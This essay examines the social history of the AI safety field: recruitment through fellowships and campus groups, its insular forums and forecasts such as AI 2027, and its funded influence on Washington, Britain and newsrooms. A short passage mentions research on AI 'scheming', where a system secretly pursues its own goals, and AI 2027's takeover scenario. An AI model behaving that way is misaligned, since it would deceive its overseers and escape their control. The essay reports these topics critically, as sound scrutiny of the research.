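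Training programmes have become highly selective. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) records 2,203 applications and 126 offers, a success rate of 5.7%. MATS also found that its coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors later rated their performance. References from AI safety organisations carried more weight in selection than any other kind of reference, which helps applicants who already know people in the field. Some graduates of introductory courses have complained that nobody told them how hard the next step would be.

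*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) made an earlier version of the claim that about 80% of MATS alumni stay in the field, reporting that 78% of survey respondents said they were doing alignment research or similar work. Only 72 people, or 46% of alumni, responded, so the survey confirmed such work for about 36% of all alumni. The true share was surely higher, but people who had left the field had less reason to reply. MATS gives the same warning about its 2025 alumni survey, which it treats as an upper bound. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that less prestigious fellowships probably do worse.

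Some jobs in "AI safety" are at companies building the most powerful systems. Three of the early alumni told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities, including two whose jobs at Anthropic involved pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. One contributor to the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* thought that most of the field's fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". The contributor did not mind this but wanted more programmes for experienced people who could start their own organisations.

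### Did paid groups steer newcomers?

Three months after getting involved in effective altruism, a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group went to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Almost everyone he met at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. He later decided that he had been in no position to judge, because he had spent only a few days talking with confident strangers and had no time to look for counterarguments.

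He then did much the same to others. As president, on pay he called "outrageous", he asked five students finishing an introductory course which problem was most pressing. Two said global health, one said climate change and two said AI safety, though neither of the last two had a background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences and workshops, and did not follow up with the other three. This can change a group without anyone lying, because the students who care most about AI get the attention and the travel, many of the others gradually leave, and the next year's organisers come from those who stayed.

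Courses made some room for dissent. For *The Future Fund Runs Out* (2024), a Yale Herald reporter sat in on a Yale reading group during its week on critiques of effective altruism. The discussion leader directed the students to an article by Dylan Matthews, a journalist who is himself an effective altruist.

The former president suspected he was exaggerating organisers' power, because the students who became most committed probably held similar views already. This fits Adam, who feared superintelligence before he got to Harvard, better than Mukobi, who arrived with other concerns. A prominent effective altruist who replied to the former president admitted feeling similar pressure. He thought local groups were especially prone to the problem because it is easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. But he said the movement's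 leading researchers were much less certain than newcomers tended to assume.

The funder's account of retreats is close to the critic's. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a grantmaker, speculates that meeting people at a similar stage leads participants to seriously consider a career change they had thought about only in the abstract. This is a great benefit if AI is as dangerous as the organisers believe, but otherwise it sends talented people into the wrong work. Retreats would be equally persuasive in either case, so the number of converts is not evidence that the organisers are right.

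One remedy was to split the groups. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, leading effective altruists strongly agreed that top universities should have separate groups for effective altruism and AI, and that most outreach about AI should leave out effective altruist ideas. With separate groups, a student who comes to discuss malaria is less likely to be steered towards AI. But the AI groups have even less reason to ask whether another problem matters more.

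### Was global poverty a front?

A more serious accusation is that the movement misled people about its purpose. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that its leaders used the same words to mean different things to different audiences. According to Gleiberman, the public and new recruits heard that "doing good" meant helping the world's poorest people, while committed members understood it to mean preventing extinction, above all from AI, and led recruits from the first idea to the second in small steps. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher hostile to the AI safety movement, made the charge more bluntly in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, writing that the founders planned the deception "from day one".

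Some evidence suggests that effective altruists played down existential risk in public. In 2011 an influential member of Giving What We Can wrote on a forum that the group's careers project, later 80,000 Hours, should talk publicly about "lives saved" and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for bringing people to "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, said that even people who, like him, supported AI charities agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jan Kulveit, who joined the movement in 2016, found that its introductory material was largely about poverty, while the people at its centre mostly favoured work on the far future. With some exaggeration, he compared the arrangement to a conspiracy or a church.

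Sebo (2024) gives a philosophical reason to take the worry seriously. A moral theory is "esoteric" if following it sometimes means not promoting it openly, and a movement that judges everything by results could decide that this applies to itself. Sebo tentatively argues that effective altruism is "partly esoteric", because doing the most good requires people to pursue more immediate aims. He adds that only empirical evidence can settle how esoteric it is.

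But the leaders published much of the supposedly hidden view. In 2012 MacAskill wrote on two public forums that new members often began with poverty or animals and later came to believe that existential risk mattered more. Such changes of mind are compatible with honest argument. 80,000 Hours ranked AI first on its website from 2016, and Open Philanthropy announced that year that it would give AI priority. A 2019 guide for members warned against a "bait and switch" and told them to mention a wide range of causes. One contributor to *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* complained that editions of the movement's handbook had used much of the space meant for other causes to argue for AI.

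The quotations also come from people with different roles. Yudkowsky and Alexander belonged to the rationalist community and didn't run the organisations that recruited for effective altruism. Several others whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, including Kulveit, were complaining about the practice. Their complaints are good evidence that it happened, but not that the founders had agreed on it from the start.

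Donations to malaria charities bought malaria nets, even if the movement's leaders thought other causes were more important. Open Philanthropy's spending is also evidence against the idea that poverty was only bait. By McAleese's count, AI safety had received only 12% of it. The Washington Post's broader figure of nearly half a billion dollars, which includes general work on effective altruism and existential risk, would raise the share to about 18%. The rest went to causes including global health and farm animal welfare.

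Gleiberman's case is stronger on recruitment. A movement that spends most of its money on the poor can still use poverty to attract people it hopes to move to another cause. For the years before 2016, the evidence supports a limited version of this charge. Some influential members wanted introductory material to say less about existential risk than they thought it deserved, and much of the material did say less. By 2022, when Mukobi invited Stanford students to his seminar, he made AI the subject of the invitation and left out effective altruism.

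## Forums, forecasts and papers: how closed the field was

Recruits who became researchers joined a field with its own places to publish and its own ways of deciding whom to believe. Universities, journals and grant panels do this work in most sciences, but people worried about an AI catastrophe did much of it themselves, on websites they ran and with money from donors who shared their worries.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) is the main study of how the field was built. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published it in the journal *First Monday*. They treat the field as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and methods of producing knowledge, and examine four of its sites: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In an interview with Hendrix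 (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said they began the work in 2022, when FTX was putting money into a community she remembered from graduate school as tight-knit but outside the mainstream.

Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's own output and asked how its social, intellectual and organisational habits keep it going. This method can show how a forum or a prize works, but not whether the field was more closed than other young fields, because they chose not to study a comparison group, such as AI ethics, in any depth. Their paper also had friendly referees, as it appeared in a special issue on power and ideology in AI whose contributors reviewed one another's work.

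### Forums and career advice

Much of the discussion takes place on three linked websites. LessWrong is the oldest, the EA Forum covers all of effective altruism's causes, and the AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong for technical work. Researchers post drafts, half-finished ideas and replies to each other, and readers comment and vote, often within hours. Votes from users with high scores count for more, so people the community already respects have the most influence over what others see. The posts and comments form a public record of the argument, and regular contributors build reputations through them.

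That reputation determines who gets into the inner forum. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late-2025 assessment in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that newcomers to the Alignment Forum must earn "significant trust" from existing members. Working on alignment for a living is not enough, and the forum's advice is to post a lot of good work on LessWrong. Even a professor with a long record in machine learning therefore starts as an outsider, and people without degrees can get in by writing well.

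LessWrong has hosted some odd claims, such as that AI systems might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who works on safety himself, wrote to forum users that such claims lead some established researchers to place LessWrong's users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and are most confident.

Career advice based on the forums' conclusions influences which jobs people choose, and the forums cite that advice in return. The EA Forum's reference entry on *AI safety* reports that 80,000 Hours rates technical safety research a "priority path". A student who reads the same judgement in both places may think two independent sources agree, though both are part of the effective altruism movement.

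Ahmed told Hendrix that outsiders could easily miss the movement's involvement. She and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention that a project was related to EA. Some computer science professors took FTX Future Fund money to take a term off from teaching, and regarded it as an ordinary grant. When she presented the work at Princeton, an audience member asked whether the field had a culture of disclosure like that for tobacco-funded research. She thought the field's habits were the opposite, but gave no figure for how often people hid the connection to EA.

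### Forecasts

Forecasters use surveys, trends in computing power and a good deal of judgement to produce a date or a probability. That number is easy to repeat and can seem better founded than it is.

Some critics think the case for AI safety relies on multiplying a minute probability by an enormous harm. The same EA Forum entry counters this with higher estimates from a survey of about 700 machine learning researchers. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, and 48% of them put the chance at 10% or higher. The survey is also evidence against the charge of insularity, since the community used outsiders' estimates. But only about 17% of the researchers invited to take part replied, and knowing how to build a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting its effect on civilisation.

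Some forecasters do have good track records. Scott Alexander told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Eli Lifland, a member of a champion forecasting team, was plausibly the best forecaster in the world by forecasters' technical measures. Success in tournaments is some evidence of sound judgement, but most tournament questions settle within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting superintelligence.

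Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many rationalist friends, argues in *EA Safety* (2026) that rationalists express doubt within a model but seldom doubt the model itself. Someone may carefully lower an estimate from 80% to 60% without asking whether the calculation omits something that another discipline or moral tradition would notice.

### From a forum post to the newspapers

The date 2027 is an example of an estimate that spread beyond the forums. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo posted a year-by-year story about the future of AI on LessWrong. He had meant to continue it to AGI but, as he later admitted, "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. After working at OpenAI, he returned to the story with a team, and in April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass people at everything.

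The team, which included Lifland, was well connected. *AI 2027* introduces two other members: Thomas Larsen, who had done research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded a policy group, and Romeo Dean, a former fellow at another policy group. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The team put it on its own website, supporters posted links on the forums, and the New York Times reported on it the day it came out. In May, Vice President JD Vance told a Times columnist that he had read it.

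Readers who knew *AI 2027* only by its title missed much of the uncertainty in its estimate. Kokotajlo had written that the team was "highly uncertain". They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later, so they thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by then.

Detailed criticism came afterwards, in June 2025, when a pseudonymous critic challenged the scenario's timeline model on the same forums. The authors accepted some of the objections. Journal referees might have caught the mistakes before any newspaper printed the date, but a journal might also have taken a year to publish a forecast of events only two years away.

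Vocabulary spread in the same way. Forum users' shorthand "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably bad, reached the US Senate. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests at one of his AI forums, in turn, for their estimates.

### Research papers

Many safety papers begin as forum posts and end as preprints, which authors put online before peer review. Computer scientists of all kinds post preprints, but many safety researchers did not go on to publish in refereed venues. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. An unrefereed paper gains authority from its authors'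 standing, discussion on the forums, and the researchers and funders who build on it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers for signs of careful practice. Nine discussed their limitations in some substance, and four reported worst-case results or deliberate attempts to make a system fail. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie acknowledges that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research too, so the result doesn't show that safety papers are worse than others. Navaie argues that they need to be better because wrongly believing a system to be safe could be catastrophic.

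A small group that expects to find something may also find it too easily. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. They believe enthusiasm led the ape researchers to read too much into what they saw. They point out that most of the papers reporting scheming were written by a small, overlapping set of authors who had already argued that superintelligence could be near. The critics want stricter tests because they take the danger seriously.

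Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, attracted a surge of interest that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called "misguided". He attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to this work ignore academic conferences and so rediscover old methods.

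Hendrycks runs one of the field's best-known organisations, so insiders evidently do disagree in public. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts, many of whom held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewers found more opposition to such views than they had expected, and the field seemed more divided than an outsider might think.

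People who reject the shared premises have had a harder time. Carla Cremer, one of the two critics whom senior scholars had warned about losing grants, wrote in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that disagreeing with some of the movement's core assumptions had become exhausting. By 2021 she and her co-author, Luke Kemp, thought much of the methodology of existential risk research made no sense.

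### Prize competitions

Prize competitions usually require no degree or academic post, and they sometimes produce a new researcher. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its own estimates of the danger from AI.

The practice continues in *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, a 2026 competition with about $200,000 in prizes. The sponsors set each award by how much an entry "moves" them. They want help building tools that show where a claim came from and how well the evidence supports it. They prefer a few large prizes to many small ones and will add money if they receive enough strong entries.

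A competition that pays people to change a funder's mind is more open than most grantmaking. But the funder chooses the question and judges the answers, so entrants do best if they start from premises it already accepts. The beliefs the funder keeps also look stronger afterwards, because it can point out that it offered a large sum for the best argument against them.

### Who writes papers with whom

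Ahmed and colleagues described a closed community but didn't measure how closed it was. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measured one kind of separation, between AI safety and AI ethics, by looking at who writes papers with whom.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues. Four covered machine learning and AI in general, five covered language processing, and three specialised in ethics, safety or security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as safety or ethics if it matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed if it matched both, as 9.5% did. They classified authors by the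 same method and analysed the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. Among collaborations involving safety authors, 73.5% were within their camp, compared with 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration between the camps lowers both camps' figures but counts only once in the total. These percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 were within ethics and 17 were between the two. If authors had ignored the divide when choosing partners, about half would have been between the two. Ethics researchers kept to their own side nearly as much as safety researchers did.

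The study also found that 51% of the repeat authors had mixed records, which suggests the two camps were not sealed. The three percentages fit together exactly if there are two camps and no third group, so the calculation seems either to have left out the mixed authors or to have assigned each of them to a camp. Either way, the 83.1% figure does not mean that four fifths of all collaborations were between people who worked only on safety or only on ethics.

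Roytburg and Miller also say in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking someone in safety to someone in ethics, and found that 88.1% of these chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. They then assigned the safety and ethics labels at random and repeated the calculation.

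| Measure | Actual camps | Random camps |
|---|---|---|
| Chains through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows hardly change, so the divide explains little of this concentration. In this network, a few prolific people connect almost everyone, whatever the subject. The last row is better evidence of separation, though the effect is modest. Two ethics authors had a 15.0% chance of being linked within five steps, which is even lower than the chance for an ethics author and a safety author.

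These findings don't measure effective altruism, because Roytburg and Miller did not record who belonged to the movement or took its money. Their safety keywords include "explainability", "testing" and "validation", which computer scientists with no interest in human extinction also use routinely. They left out preprints and company reports, and their conference records contain no forum posts, so they missed much of the work that Ahmed and colleagues described. Academic papers on safety and on ethics mostly have different authors, but the study can't show that effective altruists caused this.

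### Why work outside universities?

For years, researchers who took AI catastrophe seriously had little choice but to rely on the forums and donors that let them study it. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young academic who needed publications and a permanent job would have been unwise to choose the subject. The special issue that published Ahmed's paper also collected work that had struggled to get published. Some earlier reviewers had objected that the papers were too negative about the computing community.

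Forum discussion can also be faster than peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A warning about a model is much less useful if the company has replaced the model by the time the referees reply. The reviews may also be careless. Reviewing is unpaid, and so many academics now give the work to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has condemned the practice. A good forum discussion can be more thorough, and anyone can read it.

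The quality of review in forum comments depends on who takes part. Commenters who share an author's premises are more likely to notice a slip in the reasoning than a mistake in those premises. Much of the field works in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This makes sense for one team, but if every team does it, the field stays narrow. Outsiders also have less reason to trust a finding that only the author's friends have checked.

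AI safety researchers lost little by staying outside universities when hardly any academics would read their work. Now that many would, the case for staying outside is much weaker, except for research that is urgent or needs access to the newest models.

### Into the mainstream

Safety has become an ordinary subject at the main AI conferences, and Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students. Roytburg and Miller counted 510 papers on safety or ethics at their twelve venues in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024. Their 2025 count was 1,275, but it leaves out two of the largest conferences. Papers that matched only safety keywords made up 45% of the six-year total. More than three quarters of all the papers came from general conferences on AI or language processing. Those conferences were also growing, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

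The subject seems to have entered universities faster than the community has. With keywords this broad, many of the papers must come from people who have never posted on LessWrong. Within the movement, *Disciplined iconoclasm* recommends academic journals and conferences to effective altruists who want to reform the world's ideas. *Whose Safety?* (2026), published in November, still describes the safety community as "dynamic, yet insular" and says that it developed mainly outside the academy, but it takes much of this picture from the study by Ahmed and colleagues. Roytburg and Miller presented their own paper at a 2026 conference that covers both safety and ethics. They noted that its call for papers still tended to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

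## Access to governments and the press

In the early 2020s, few officials in Washington or London knew much about AI, and donors in the effective altruism movement helped supply people who did. The donors funded staff in Congress and federal agencies, research at think tanks, and later journalists and online video makers.

### The Horizon fellowship

The best-known programme began in January 2022, when Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2.87 million for a technology policy fellowship that carried its name. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran it. He had helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy. He met engineers there who wanted to work on policy but had no experience of it. After one round of fellows, Zwetsloot moved the programme to a separate non-profit, the Horizon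 Institute for Public Service.

Zwetsloot described how the fellowship works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon chooses the fellows and trains them part-time for about ten weeks in how Washington makes policy. Fellows then talk to government offices and think tanks until they find a match, and Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000. AI companies paid far more, but Zwetsloot didn't want to attract people who would later turn down a government salary.

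According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or the executive branch. An office that hosts a fellow paid by Horizon therefore gets an extra member of staff free of charge. By the newspaper's count in late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others went to the White House, the departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

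The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, with 35 more to come in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The TechCongress fellowship placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Horizon's 2026 group is more than twice as large, though some of its fellows go to agencies and think tanks. Most former fellows stay in policy work, so the number of alumni in Washington grows every year.

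Outsiders can no longer easily tell who funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. The two largest 2024 grants listed in Grantable's summary of tax filings, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, were $7.5 million and $3.4 million, both from charities that pass on money for other donors. The filings name the charities but not those donors.

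### What Politico reported

Politico investigated the fellowship in October 2023. Lazzaro (2023) summarised its findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, reporting that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat with a plan to license AI companies, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

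Lazzaro called this influence covert, but Politico had found the OpenAI connection in the fellow's biography on Horizon's own website. The New American quoted Politico's account of this in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*.

Politico inferred from these placements that the fellows were part of a network steering Washington towards long-term risks. Critics told its reporter that this focus could distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not draft laws or brief members of Congress on subjects in which their funders have an interest.

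Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in how Horizon screened, trained or placed fellows. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. One fellow had helped run a federal programme that gave out free COVID tests, and others had worked on auditing AI tools for fairness. The claim of separation is weaker for 2022, when the fellowship was still Open Philanthropy's own programme.

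A donor can influence policy without giving instructions, by paying for people who are likely to share its concerns. It is unclear how far this happened. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Politico showed where the fellows worked, which establishes that they had access but not that they changed any decision. The Washington Examiner came closest to showing influence with the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the bill in August 2025. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Many national security conservatives wanted tighter controls on chips, so Banks might well have introduced the same bill without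 a fellow.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more specific objection in Politico's story. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted companies to obtain a government licence before working on advanced AI. Raji said only some companies would be able to comply, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". According to The New American, she also thought Open Philanthropy favoured licensing because it would benefit companies in Open Philanthropy's own network. She wanted lawmakers to focus on privacy, misinformation and copyright instead.

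Her prediction depends on how the cost of a licence varies with the size of the company. If the lawyers, testing and security cost $5 million a year for any applicant, a company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%.

Levine replied that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would burden companies with vast resources and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. The start-up in the example would then pay nothing. But a challenger with $100 million in revenue that had just begun to build such models would pay 5% of its revenue, fifty times the leader's rate. An exemption for weaker models protects small companies only until they try to compete at the top, which is when Raji's argument is strongest. More companies will also cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, unless officials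 raise it.

Congress did not enact the licensing plan, so its effects can't be observed. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, was milder. It required companies to report how they trained and tested their most powerful models, but not to get permission to build them. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, more than any known model had used by then. This exempted small companies, and a report costs very little compared with training such a model.

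The chip controls that many effective altruists support don't fit Raji's argument neatly either. They reduce foreign sales for Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, although giving American buyers priority would probably help the big American AI companies.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that by 2026 OpenAI and Meta were backing political funds that attacked AI safety groups. Two of the largest companies would have little reason to do this if they expected the movement's proposals to protect them. However, the funds claim that the proposed rules would favour Anthropic, a version of Raji's argument in which one large company gains at the expense of the others.

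### RAND and Biden's executive order

The best evidence of influence on an official text concerns RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American government since shortly after the Second World War. Its president, Jason Matheny, founded CSET and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. He had also led technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*.

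Open Philanthropy gave RAND three large gifts in 2023 and let Matheny decide how to spend them. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records $5.5 million in April, which Matheny put into policy training and research. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* (2023) records $16.5 million for biosecurity in May. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists another $10.5 million in October, under risks from advanced AI. Together the gifts equalled about 9% of RAND's annual revenue of more than $350 million. RAND could easily have survived without them, but its new AI programmes probably relied on them much more.

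That October, Matheny said at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4 of the order, which contained the reporting rule. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

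Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later wrote to Matheny demanding documents. He pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the director of a RAND centre on technology and security, had made to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks before it was issued. Cruz opposed the order and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, but his figure of $16 million for RAND's AI work matches the April and October gifts.

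RAND therefore helped write the order, though how much it wrote is disputed. The six matching recommendations don't settle this, because White House officials may already have agreed with them. It is even less clear how much difference Open Philanthropy's money made. Matheny had recently worked in the White House and could have got officials there to listen to him without it. The October gift came too late to have paid for much of the drafting, though the April one may have helped. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave another $6 million, which Matheny allocated to RAND's technology and security centre, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024).

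RAND researchers warned in 2024 that a new president could overturn the order. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Britain before the Bletchley summit

In Britain the warnings reached ministers mainly through a public statement and a few well-connected advisers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it. In June Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced that Britain would hold a global summit on AI. Policymakers were in "a state of panic" at the time, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

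Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, knew the heads of the leading AI companies. Time reports that he helped to design the government's Frontier AI Taskforce that spring and later led negotiations at the summit. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) notes that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

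That September, Politico reported on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's plans. Byline Times (2023) then reported on conflicts of interest in the taskforce. One member, Paul Christiano, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and his Alignment Research Center was one of the government's partners for the summit. He had also worked at OpenAI, and the responsible department didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company.

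These connections raise fair questions about whose interests the taskforce served, but they don't show who persuaded Sunak. He heard similar warnings from people in the effective altruism movement and from company executives, some of whom had signed the same statement, so nobody can now separate the effects of the two groups.

The November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park covered only the most advanced general-purpose models. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* called this emphasis disappointing. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had defended it by saying that nobody had done in-depth work solely on the frontier of AI. AlgorithmWatch replied that many well-funded organisations, often with links to technology companies, worked on catastrophic risks. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agreed that the summit had pushed long-term risks to the front of the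 discussion, but judged it a substantive contribution to international governance.

The taskforce has outlasted Biden's order. By June 2023 several companies had promised it priority access to their models for safety testing. It became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and the United States, Singapore and Japan set up similar bodies.

Industry also kept its access after the change of government in 2024. That November, Hassabis was the guest at the cabinet meeting where Keir Starmer's ministers agreed on their commitment to AI.

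### How much industry spends

The five biggest technology companies (Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google) together paid almost $69 million for federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent non-profit, about 4% of that. The companies' lobbying money for that year would have covered the base salaries of about 650 Horizon fellows, while Horizon placed just over 80 in four years.

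The lobbying figure covers these companies' lobbying in Washington on all issues, including tax and competition, so only part of it concerned AI. But it leaves out smaller companies and the access that executives get because of who they are. When the Senate began its private sessions on AI in September 2023, it invited the heads of the big technology companies to give their views. A fellow may still have more influence than a lobbyist who costs the same, because the fellow works inside the office and can help draft the text that lobbyists are trying to change.

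### Journalists on fellowships

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, runs a programme for newsrooms much like Horizon's. It trains reporters in AI and places them at news organisations for about nine months. For 2026 it offered to pay early-career fellows $60,000 to $80,000 and senior ones up to $110,000, according to Talking Biz News. Hosts have included Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian and NBC News. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. Transformer, the publication that reported on AI safety's insularity, is also a Tarbell project.

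In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter, and that one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC then added a disclosure. Semafor, which had itself briefly taken a Tarbell fellow, reported the dispute in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told Tani that a strict firewall separated Tarbell's funding from its fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directed coverage. Staff at several host newsrooms confirmed that their own editors supervised the fellows. Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

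Tarbell's recruitment supports part of this concern. An EA Forum post, *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, described ideal applicants as people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A newsroom that takes someone chosen this way may get more stories about those risks even if nobody outside directs the reporter. The next year's advertisement, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, called instead for people "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology. It also stated that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which is closer to advocacy than most newsrooms would like. NBC's readers should have learned about the funding from the start.

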